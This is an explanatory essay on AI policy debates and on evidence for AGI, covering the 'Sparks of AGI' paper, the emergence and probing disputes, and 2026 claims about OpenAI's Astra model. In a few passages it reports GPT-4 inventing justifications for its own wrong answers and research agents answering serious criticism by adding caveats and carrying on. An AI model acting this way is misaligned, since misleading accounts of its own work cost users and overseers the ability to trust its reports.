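The available funding figures are incomplete. Müller and Spielkamp, citing a 2023 survey of the field, report that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Swoboda and colleagues cite $25.2 billion of investment in generative AI in 2023 alone, 75 times as much. Neither source gives a comparable total for research on present harms, so readers cannot use these figures to compare its funding with that of safety research.

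Even a large funding gap between alignment research and AI ethics wouldn't prove that alignment distracts from ethics. A donor who stopped funding alignment research might give the money to malaria prevention rather than to a study of biased hiring software. Swoboda and colleagues say that AI ethics organisations kept their funding as concern about extinction grew, and that public interest in AI ethics, judged by Google searches, held steady or rose. They also doubt that fear of extinction attracted investors, since ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

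Equity critics concede there may be trade-offs. A developer worried about present harms might spend a month removing biased and abusive text from the training data, which might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

The laws they examine are also evidence against the claim that concern about catastrophic risks distracts from present harms. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one that focused on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. This evidence is now old. California and New York have since passed safety laws for the largest developers, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

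Trump did so in the name of American leadership in AI, not to make room for work on extinction. In September 2026 he also rejected new controls, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president, The New Indian Express reports in *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide*. This evidence suggests that the desire for speed has set back both people who worry about discrimination and people who worry about extinction more than either group has set back the other.

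Influence can also work through people, which surveys and lists of laws would not reveal. Müller and Spielkamp cite Max Katz, who was placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022 through an Open Philanthropy fellowship. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that one side had access to an important office. Showing that it distracted the office from other issues would require knowing what Heinrich's staff would have worked on otherwise.

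Talk of extinction may not even help the people who use it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on the public and report that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation. Public concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Coxon's post reached a huge audience in 2026, but that does not show that it built a lasting movement.

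### Views from the Global South

Some writers see extinction as a concern of people who have few other worries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy parties in the global North of "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". It argues that fear of extinction increases investment in the digital economy while former colonies bear much of the burden. It cites misinformation campaigns in Kenya, which did damage even before large language models existed.

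The same article says people should not play down existential risks entirely, but it argues that the Northern critics' focus on immediate harms also fails to capture what AI may do in the South. Britain's House of Lords, for example, dismissed apocalyptic fears as exaggerated and listed nearer security risks, including cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. Such a list might well leave out the workers in Nairobi who label the data.

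Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis instead questions whether the argument for AI catastrophe works. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) finds that *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* both rely on a chain of reasoning from Good and Bostrom, in which an intelligence explosion leads to superintelligence, which leads to lethal misalignment. He is sceptical and tests each link. The merit of his objections does not depend on where he lives.

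Governments in the South have also treated the subject as their concern. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that signed the declaration at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next year Kenya became the only African founding member of an international network of government AI safety institutes. Members can attend meetings but cannot veto what American companies do.

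O'Sullivan prefers to focus on people who are building alternatives. In the passages Slashdot quotes, he mentions Te Mana Raraunga in New Zealand and the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada, which treat data as belonging to a community that must consent to its use. He also mentions modest, locally run AI systems for healthcare, farming and education in poorer countries. These systems give people control over the AI they use, but do not protect them from a dangerous system built elsewhere. If equity means that those who bear a risk should have a say in it, people in the Global South have a strong claim to a part in AI safety, because extinction would kill them too, though they would have done almost nothing to cause it.

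### Harms that add up

Hinton told CNN in 2023 that his concerns were different from Gebru's, which he did not think "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, cites this as an example of a division she rejects. She distinguishes two ways in which AI could end or permanently ruin civilisation. A "decisive" catastrophe is abrupt and caused by a superintelligence, as in the story of the paperclip maker. In an "accumulative" one, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years until it can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

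She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, in which no single problem threatens humanity on its own. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and tailored propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves and trust the authorities less. Household devices are full of security holes that criminals can use to launch attacks.

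Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and people riot. Governments call for calm, but few people believe them, and countries busy with their own emergencies can't organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Each failure makes the next one worse, without a superintelligence planning any of it.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more connected, citing how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. But the world also recovered from COVID-19, partly because those connections let countries share research and vaccines. Torres cites an estimate that three billion people would survive a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, and those survivors could presumably rebuild. Kasirzadeh's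 scenario makes a terrible collapse easy to imagine, but it does less to show that it would be permanent, which it must be to count as existential.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to watch for warning signs in each part of society, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread from one bank to the rest. She would add central oversight of the most advanced systems to guard against a decisive catastrophe. She admits that researchers still have to work out which warning signs to look for.

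Even with these gaps, Kasirzadeh's account gives the two camps something to investigate together. Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar path, in which human rights violations erode democracy until countries can no longer cooperate against a serious threat. If that can happen, someone who cares only about survival has a reason to fight surveillance and disinformation now. They wouldn't have the same reason to fight every present harm, since Kasirzadeh says not all of them have existential implications.

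Equity critics may not want their concerns defended on the grounds that the harms they describe add to existential risk. If the police arrest the wrong man because of a face-recognition error, they have done him an injustice, whether or not it brings civilisation closer to collapse. A government that acted only on harms that add to that risk could leave him in jail.

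## The "Sparks of AGI" paper and its critics

Equity critics can make most of their case without settling how capable AI is, but people who expect AGI to cure diseases or end humanity have to settle that question and say what evidence would show that AGI is close. A long dispute over that evidence began in March 2023, when Sébastien Bubeck and thirteen colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. In about 155 pages, they argued that it was reasonable to see GPT-4, OpenAI's new model, as an early and incomplete version of AGI.

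### Early access and a borrowed definition

Microsoft is a close partner of OpenAI, and Bubeck's team started experimenting with GPT-4 in 2022, months before the public could use it. OpenAI was still developing the model, which then handled only text.

The team put little weight on standard benchmarks, for reasons Bubeck gave on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). The makers of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had hidden a code in the files so that people could tell whether a model had trained on them, and GPT-4 knew the code. Exams written for people have a different flaw, because they don't test abilities that every human candidate has, such as remembering the day before. So the researchers invented tasks they thought GPT-4 could not have seen, and asked follow-up questions about its answers, much as a psychologist might.

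"Sparks of AGI" takes its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 academics signed in 1994. The statement defines intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Bubeck and colleagues used "AGI" to mean a system that has these abilities at or above the human level.

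### The main trials

Bubeck's three-year-old daughter loves unicorns, so for the most famous test he asked GPT-4 to draw one in TikZ, a language for putting diagrams into mathematical papers. A TikZ program is a list of commands, such as one that places an ellipse at certain coordinates, so the model had to work out where each part of the animal belonged without seeing the picture. The drawing was crude but recognisable. The researchers then altered the code, deleted the part that drew the horn, and asked GPT-4 to restore it, which it did. They concluded that the model could "see", although it worked only with text.

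For programming, "Sparks of AGI" used 100 problems that the practice website LeetCode had published after October 8, 2022. According to the paper, GPT-4's pre-training had ended by then. The table shows how many each solved on the first attempt.

| Difficulty | GPT-4 | An earlier OpenAI model (text-davinci-003) | LeetCode users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68% | 50% | 72% |
| Medium | 40% | 16% | 38% |
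| Hard | 11% | 0% | 7% |
| All | 38% | 19% | 38% |

GPT-4 doubled the earlier model's score and matched the average user. It also passed mock interviews for software engineers at Amazon, Google and Meta, and beat every human user on the Amazon one. In the podcast, Bubeck called it "absolutely superhuman at coding", which is hard to reconcile with its failure on eight out of nine hard problems. He was more careful about the interviews, and said it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4 as an engineer.

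GPT-4 solved 87.1% of a set of school math word problems and 42.5% of a harder set from competitions. In one of its first requests, the team asked GPT-4 to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, with every line rhyming. GPT-4 also proved a simplified version of a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, but it skipped a step. At least one reader thought the proof was nonsense until others filled in the algebra.

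The researchers tested GPT-4's use of tools by telling it that it could call a search engine, a calculator and a function that returns a chosen letter of a word. It called the right tool at the right moment. But when they gave it functions that worked backwards, it used them as if they were the normal ones. In another trial, a person followed the model's advice on how to find and fix a water leak.

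"Sparks of AGI" tested GPT-4's understanding of other people's beliefs with an updated version of a classic test for children. In one question, Alice saves a photo in a shared folder, and Bob secretly moves it to another. GPT-4 correctly answered that Alice would look in the first folder, since she doesn't know about the move. Bubeck cited a finding that ChatGPT was at about the level of a seven-year-old on such questions, and said he couldn't tell GPT-4 from an adult. He also asked GPT-4 for advice after an argument with his wife, and says he learned something.

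### The failures they recorded

GPT-4 made mistakes in simple arithmetic. Asked for 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, it answered 88, then worked through the steps, got the correct answer of 92, and called the first answer a typo. The researchers gave it 100 random problems of this kind with numbers from 0 to 9, and it got 58% right. With numbers from 99 to 199, it got none right. When they told it to write down every intermediate step, it scored 100% with numbers up to 40 and 90% with numbers up to 200.

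Bubeck and colleagues blamed the way the model produces text, one word after another, with no chance to work ahead in private. This also made it worse at planning. They gave it the equation 9 × 4 + 6 × 6 = 72 and asked it to change one number on the left to make the total 99. A person would try a few changes and find that replacing the 4 with a 7 works. GPT-4 guessed and then produced a justification for the guess. Bubeck said that once the model writes a mistake, the mistake becomes part of the text it is continuing, so the model "will do anything to justify it". GPT-4 also couldn't write a poem whose last line reversed the words of the first and still made grammatical sense, because it chose the first line without considering how it would read backwards.

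GPT-4 also made up facts. When the researchers asked where the McDonald's at Seattle's airport was, it gave gate C2 instead of B3.

### What "sparks" claimed

Bubeck and colleagues claimed that GPT-4, along with models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM, was more general than any earlier AI, and that it came strikingly close to human performance on many difficult tasks. They did not claim that it could do everything a person can, or that it had goals of its own. They conceded that it fell short of their own definition, because its ability to plan was doubtful and it could not learn from experience. Its weights stayed the same after each conversation. They called the model "only a first step" towards more general systems (quoted in Mind Matters, 2023).

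In the podcast, Bubeck distinguished "lowercase" AGI, which he thought GPT-4 had reached, from "uppercase" AGI, which it would reach if it gained memory and the ability to learn. This distinction is clearer than the paper's title. According to *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a *New York Times* report reprinted in Khaleej Times, Bubeck and Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, were unsure how to describe what they had seen. They chose "sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

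The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus objected in Communications of the ACM that the claim was open to any interpretation, and asked whether a calculator might also count as an early and incomplete AGI. A calculator is a poor comparison, because the trials were meant to show that one system could attempt law, drawing and poetry. But Marcus is right that the researchers gave no threshold below which they would have concluded that GPT-4 showed no sparks of AGI.

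### Nobody else could test the model

Outsiders could not repeat the tests on the same system. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 further before releasing it, and Microsoft said the public version was less powerful than the one its researchers had tested. "Sparks of AGI" also admits in its introduction that its approach is subjective and informal and might not meet the rigorous standards of scientific evaluation. Maarten Sap, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited this admission when he accused big companies of turning the research paper format into a sales pitch.

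Defenders could reply that anyone could put the same questions to the public model. Some researchers did similar work within weeks. In *Controllable Text-to-Image Generation with GPT-4* (2023), GPT-4 wrote working TikZ code for other scenes, including a person and a bus, while GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT tended to leave out objects or detail. This suggests that the unicorn drawing was not a fluke. But tests on the public model could more easily support Bubeck's claims than refute them, because anyone could explain a failure by saying that the private version was better.

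### What GPT-4 had already read

Marcus thought the secrecy about training data was more serious. People outside OpenAI who don't know what text a model trained on can't tell whether it solved a problem or remembered the answer. Bubeck said he had the same worry at first, and after every early success he wondered whether the answer was somewhere on the internet. He said the unicorn convinced him because he was sure nobody would draw one in a mathematical language.

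Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face pointed out that there were plenty of TikZ drawings of fantasy animals online, according to *Sparks of AGI dazzle computer scientists*. The essay argues for a simpler explanation, that the model had learned to match words for a mythical animal to drawing commands. That could explain the first drawing, but it is less convincing for the missing horn, because the model couldn't locate the head in newly altered code just by remembering a picture.

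The best evidence for memorisation came from programming. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) describes how Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems that had appeared before September 5, 2021, but couldn't solve any added later.

Yet in the Microsoft trials GPT-4 solved 68% of easy LeetCode problems from late 2022. The results may differ because new LeetCode problems often resemble old ones, while Codeforces contests reward tricks that contestants haven't seen. The private model may also have been stronger, or have trained on later text than its testers realised. Outsiders couldn't choose between these explanations without the training data. A model that applies familiar methods to new cases but struggles to invent methods could produce both results, and it would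 still be doing much more than looking up answers.

The problem has persisted since GPT-4. Of 30 prominent models that researchers examined in October 2024, only nine came with information about how much their training text overlapped with the tests. Outsiders have no dependable way to measure this overlap themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites a comparison in which the results of different methods for detecting memorised test data agreed very little.

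### Examples chosen by hand

"Sparks of AGI" presents examples that the researchers selected. One is a puzzle about piling up a laptop, a bottle, a nail, a book and nine eggs so that nothing falls. GPT-4 startled the researchers by telling them to spread the eggs in three rows on the book and lay the laptop on top. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, later asked GPT-4 to stack a toothpick, a bowl of pudding, a glass of water and a marshmallow. It proposed sticking the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick, and balancing the full glass of water on the marshmallow.

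One bad answer is no more representative than one good one. A single case can show that a system is able to do something, but not how often it will do it. A fair test would use a few hundred stacking problems chosen in advance, give them to people as well, and report every result. Bubeck's team did something close to this for programming and arithmetic, where GPT-4 looks much more ordinary than in the paper's showpiece examples. They had a reason to use single cases elsewhere, since there is no agreed way to score a rhyming proof.

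Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made a similar distinction in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). Ringer thought the paper described interesting phenomena but also made "some really over-the-top claims", and worried that such claims lead people to trust flawed systems.

### Microsoft's stake

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, so Microsoft's researchers were assessing a product in which their employer had a large financial interest. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host a podcast about AI hype, refuse to call "Sparks of AGI" a paper and call it a "paper shaped object" instead. The AI Now Institute cites it as an example of the claims about imminent AGI that companies use to attract investment, although Bubeck and colleagues gave no date for a complete AGI.

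Microsoft's interest was more complicated than this suggests. OpenAI's licence to Microsoft excluded AGI, so a finding that GPT-4 was AGI could have ended Microsoft's rights to the model. Elon Musk used the paper to argue this when he sued OpenAI in 2024. Calling GPT-4 an early and incomplete AGI let Microsoft benefit from the excitement without giving up those rights. None of this shows that the researchers were insincere, and they published the failures that critics later quoted. But Microsoft's stake made it more important for people without one to repeat the trials, which they couldn't do.

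### The 1994 editorial

"Sparks of AGI" took its definition of intelligence from "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement that the psychologist Linda Gottfredson drafted and the *Wall Street Journal* published on December 13, 1994. Gottfredson had asked 131 researchers to sign it, and 52 agreed. The statement responded to criticism of *The Bell Curve*, a book by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published earlier that year. It defended the book's claims about race, including the claim that differences in average IQ between racial and ethnic groups may be partly genetic. Mainstream scientists now consider that view discredited.

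Critics who trace the pursuit of AGI to eugenics saw this citation as support for their account. The sentence that Bubeck and colleagues borrowed doesn't mention race, and they could have written a similar list of abilities without the editorial. Citing it was careless, but that doesn't affect GPT-4's LeetCode results.

The editorial causes a second problem, which does affect the argument. *The General Intelligence of Robots* (2024), a blog post, explains that "general intelligence" has two meanings. AI researchers usually mean the ability to use knowledge for many different tasks. Psychologists often mean *g*, a single factor that some of them believe influences scores on all intelligence tests. The evidence for *g* is that people who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. An examiner can therefore give someone a few puzzles and make a reasonable guess about how they would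 do on other tests.

Nobody had shown that a language model's success in some fields predicts its ability in others, and the paper contains evidence that it doesn't. A person who can prove an Olympiad problem can almost certainly work out 7 × 4 + 8 × 8, but GPT-4 got it wrong. Bubeck acknowledged the difference, calling GPT-4's intelligence very different from the human kind. But if a model's abilities don't go together as a person's do, impressive results in law and poetry are weak evidence of what it can do elsewhere.

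### Jumps that depend on the scoring

Bubeck thought intelligence had "emerged" from next-word prediction once OpenAI trained the model on a large and varied enough body of text. He called this both a reasonable hypothesis and a crazy sentence. The technical use of the word comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Researchers can't predict such an ability by extending the results of smaller models. The paper lists 137 examples, and graphs of many of them show a flat line followed by a sudden climb.

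In May 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo asked whether these jumps were a mirage. Their answer, which *Emergence* (2025) quotes at length, was that a jump can come from the researcher's choice of metric, even if the model is improving steadily. Suppose the answer to a sum has ten digits, and a model has the same chance *p* of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*<sup>10</sup>. The table shows how that chance changes as larger models raise *p* by ten percentage points at a time.

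| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls by one from each model to the next. But a researcher who marks only whole answers sees almost no correct ones from the first three models and then a steep rise. On a test of only 100 questions, the first model has about a 91% chance of getting none right, so it seems to lack an ability that it has in a very weak form. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct sums, its improvement looked smooth.

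Some jumps in ability may remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects that a continuous metric can improve even when the model has learned nothing useful. The Brier score, for example, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to each option. On questions with four equally likely answers, a model that always puts 100% on the first option averages 1.5, while one that always puts 25% on every option gets 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model scores better, even though both ignore the question and are right a quarter of the time. The same study finds that some abilities stay at the level of guessing until a model's errors in predicting text fall to a certain point, and that continuous metrics don't remove this threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language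 Models* (2025) accepts Schaeffer's criticism of all-or-nothing scoring, but reports sudden changes during training on several continuous metrics at once.

Schaeffer's argument weakens the inference from a surprising result to a sudden change inside the model. This matters for safety, because researchers who track the right measure may see a dangerous ability coming. The argument mostly doesn't apply to the Microsoft trials, because Bubeck's team compared GPT-4 with a few other models and didn't plot an ability against model size. It also doesn't make an ability less real once a model has it. All-or-nothing scoring is often right for users, since a bank transfer with nine correct digits out of ten goes to the wrong account.

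### World maps and bird inflation

*Position* (Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) challenged a different kind of evidence for AGI. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed place names to language models and recorded their internal activity. They fitted a simple formula, called a linear probe, to predict each place's latitude and longitude from this activity. The predictions were accurate enough to draw a map, and many people on X took this as proof that the models understood the world.

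Altmeyer and colleagues showed that a linear probe can recover a rough map from an untrained network. They took the coordinates of places in ten countries with strong football teams, blurred them with random noise, mixed in many meaningless numbers, and passed everything through a small network with random weights. They then fitted a linear probe to the output, and its estimates for cities not used in the fitting were still roughly correct.

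This is less damaging to Gurnee and Tegmark than it looks. The untrained network received coordinates, though blurred, while the language models received only names, so something in the models' training must have connected "Paris" with a position. The connection could come from many statements about Paris in the training text, which is the explanation Altmeyer and colleagues prefer, and it needn't involve anything like human understanding.

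Their second experiment is stronger. They used a small language model that other researchers had trained to sort statements by the US central bank into those favouring higher interest rates, those favouring lower ones, and neutral ones. A probe on its inner activity predicted inflation about as well as a simple statistical forecast. To test whether the model understood the economy, they wrote sentences about rising and falling prices, and matching sentences about birds, such as a warning that the number of doves might drift into "dovelation". As expected, the probe predicted higher inflation from the sentences about rising prices than from random noise, and lower inflation from those about falling prices. Its predictions followed the same pattern for the sentences about birds, though somewhat less strongly.

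The probe was apparently responding to language about things rising and falling. This may be partly because it had been fitted only to sentences from a central bank, so it had no chance to learn to ignore sentences about birds. The model was also far smaller than GPT-4. But the experiment shows that people were excited about the maps without a test that their favoured explanation could fail.

More generally, Altmeyer and colleagues want researchers to assume that a system is merely recombining its training data until strong tests rule this out, and to define "intelligence" and "AGI" precisely enough for outsiders to check. They warn that people, including experts under pressure to publish, readily see human qualities in machines. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, had said much the same about GPT-4. Bubeck's team used no probes, so the bird test doesn't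 bear directly on their results. The demand for a test that a claim could fail does apply to them, and the restored horn comes closer to meeting it than the egg-stacking does.

### Which failures later models overcame

The paper itself showed that GPT-4 did far better at arithmetic when it wrote down its steps, and developers have since trained models to do this without being asked. These chains of thought also let a model try one change to an equation, see that it fails and try another, which GPT-4 couldn't do.

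Planning over longer periods has also improved, though unevenly. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do days of engineering on their own, but they responded to serious criticism by adding caveats and carrying on, which resembles GPT-4 defending a bad guess. Web search has made it much easier for models to find which airport gate to go to for a hamburger. Memory has partly improved, since agents can keep notes between sessions, but lasting changes to a model's weights still generally require more training.

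Bubeck had proposed a test that he thought would leave no ambiguity, in which AI would have to prove theorems that people didn't know how to prove. GPT-4 could not do it, and he wasn't certain any successor would. His example was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge proved with Anthropic's Claude in November 2026. Memorisation might explain a unicorn but not this result, because there was no proof to memorise.

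## Whether AGI has arrived

AI has now passed the test that Bubeck thought would leave no ambiguity, yet researchers still disagree about whether AGI exists. Much of the disagreement is about what the term means, because a model can meet one definition and fall well short of another.

### What the definitions measure

The term "AGI" was at first used by a small group of researchers who kept trying to build general-purpose AI in the 1990s, when most of the field thought the idea was crazy. They cared about the breadth of a machine's abilities, and one of them, Ben Goertzel, told Musser that they always expected machines to pass the human level, which he calls "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness.

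In 2007, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also gave a formula:

intelligence = Σ 2<sup>−K</sup> × V

The sum covers every environment a computer could simulate. *V* is the reward the agent can expect to earn in an environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment with a 10-bit description gets a weight of 1/1,024, while one with a 20-bit description gets about a millionth, so a simple environment counts for more than a complicated one. A chess program scores badly because chess is only one item in the sum. The formula captures breadth well, but nobody can calculate it because no general method exists for finding the shortest program. It also doesn't show where human intelligence falls on the scale.

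Legg also co-wrote *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that rates AI systems separately on breadth and performance. An "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the top 10% and a "virtuoso" the top 1%, while a "superhuman" system beats everyone. The paper rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman but narrow, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. On this scale, AGI can have arrived years ago, as Agüera y Arcas says, and still not match people at everything, as Walsh says.

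OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that this includes a value judgement, because what counts as valuable depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. The definition may leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's child at home.

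The standard for AGI also changes over time, because when a machine does a job cheaply, the price of that job falls and people earn their money doing something else. In 1800 most people worked on farms, so by the standards of that economy, tractors and combine harvesters already outperform humans at a large part of all work. OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks bears on its definition of AGI, but the company reported no GDPval result for its Astra model, according to EconoTimes (2026).

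### A score out of 100

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and many colleagues tried to replace such arguments with a numerical score. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), they define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Their score covers ten broad abilities, each worth 10 points, taken from a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
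|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving what it knows | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total more than doubled in about two years, but both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. A colleague with the same problem would arrive every morning with a superb education and no memory of the day before. She could answer almost any question, but she would never learn which customers pay late or why the last project failed. A model with full marks for everything else would score 90 and still have this problem.

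Developers partly hide the gap by letting a model read a very long text before it answers. That works for a day's documents but less well for a year's experience. Adding the scores also makes the gap look smaller than it is. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied them, both models would have scored zero.

The equal weights are hard to defend. A deaf person would lose all 10 points for hearing and fall short of AGI, though nobody would say she lacks general intelligence. The ten abilities also come from studies of people, so the list may describe a human mind fairly well but not cover the ways a machine fails.

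### The exchange in *Nature*

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* that AI already has human-level intelligence and that the evidence is clear. Their best argument is that people judge a colleague's intelligence by what she does in many different situations, without looking inside her head. People also forgive large gaps, so a great physicist who speaks only one language still counts as intelligent. Chen and colleagues think it is unfair to require a machine to make no mistakes, know every field or think as humans do.

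They also count success on the Turing test, in which a judge chats by text and tries to tell a person from a machine. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges held five-minute conversations with a person and with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time. When the researchers told the model to play a particular character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that success on benchmarks is not general intelligence. They point out that Eugene Goostman, a much cruder chatbot, was also reported to have passed the Turing test, by exploiting gullible judges. (Marcus is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, so he doesn't object to every attempt at measurement.)

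Their best argument is that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs containing people, including ones they had never seen before. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason flexibly about people. The process matters because it affects what happens when conditions change. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a study in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but where the evidence was thin, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. In medical studies, some models stayed accurate even when researchers removed key information, which suggests that they had relied on something else. Small changes to the cases then made these models unstable.

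This is a good reason to distrust a high score by itself. The economic part of the reply is weaker. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and find such modest effects hard to reconcile with general intelligence. But in their work on adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor explain how a very capable technology could take decades to change an economy.

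Quattrociocchi and colleagues also accuse their opponents of changing what AGI has historically meant, and cite Legg and Hutter for the original meaning. But Legg and Hutter's formula measures only how much reward an agent earns and not how the agent earns it, so on this point it fits Chen's side better. The formula does require success in a very wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and both sides could accept a test of that.

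### The claims of September 2026

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he was "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, he announced the "AGI era" and said he personally thought AGI was here. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Both men have a financial interest, since Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI.

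Huang had also said months before Astra that AGI existed, but his definition was modest: an AI agent would qualify if it made an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, compared Astra with the tests for AGI that people have proposed over the years. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition or a test, and that researchers have never agreed on one. Some of the proposed tests suit a robot better than a language model, such as the "coffee test", in which a machine must walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. For others, such as Turing's, the society found evidence only from earlier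 GPT models.

Astra's results were strong but uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests ordinary computer use. Most office workers would do much better on the second and score close to zero on the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed five numbers in its announcement after publishing it. The reported rate at which Astra makes things up went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%.

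The AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with what several have done. That same month, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra helped convert it into a form that a computer could check. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, calls Astra amazing but accuses some of its admirers of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

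### Why Astra got two scores on one test

Brockman's favourite evidence was ARC-AGI-3, a collection of small computer games without instructions. At each step, the AI receives a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and a list of legal moves (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). It has to find out what the squares represent, what its moves do and how to win.

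The foundation behind the test, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It therefore counts moves as well as wins. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human moves / AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs 20 moves where a person needs 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%, so trying moves at random until something works is nearly useless. People with no practice can solve all the games, but when the test came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.37%.

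Six months later, Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and determines what it can remember. In the standard harness, Astra could carry only the notes it wrote from one move to the next. The "provider adapter" used features that OpenAI built for its models to keep Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the earlier part of a long game.

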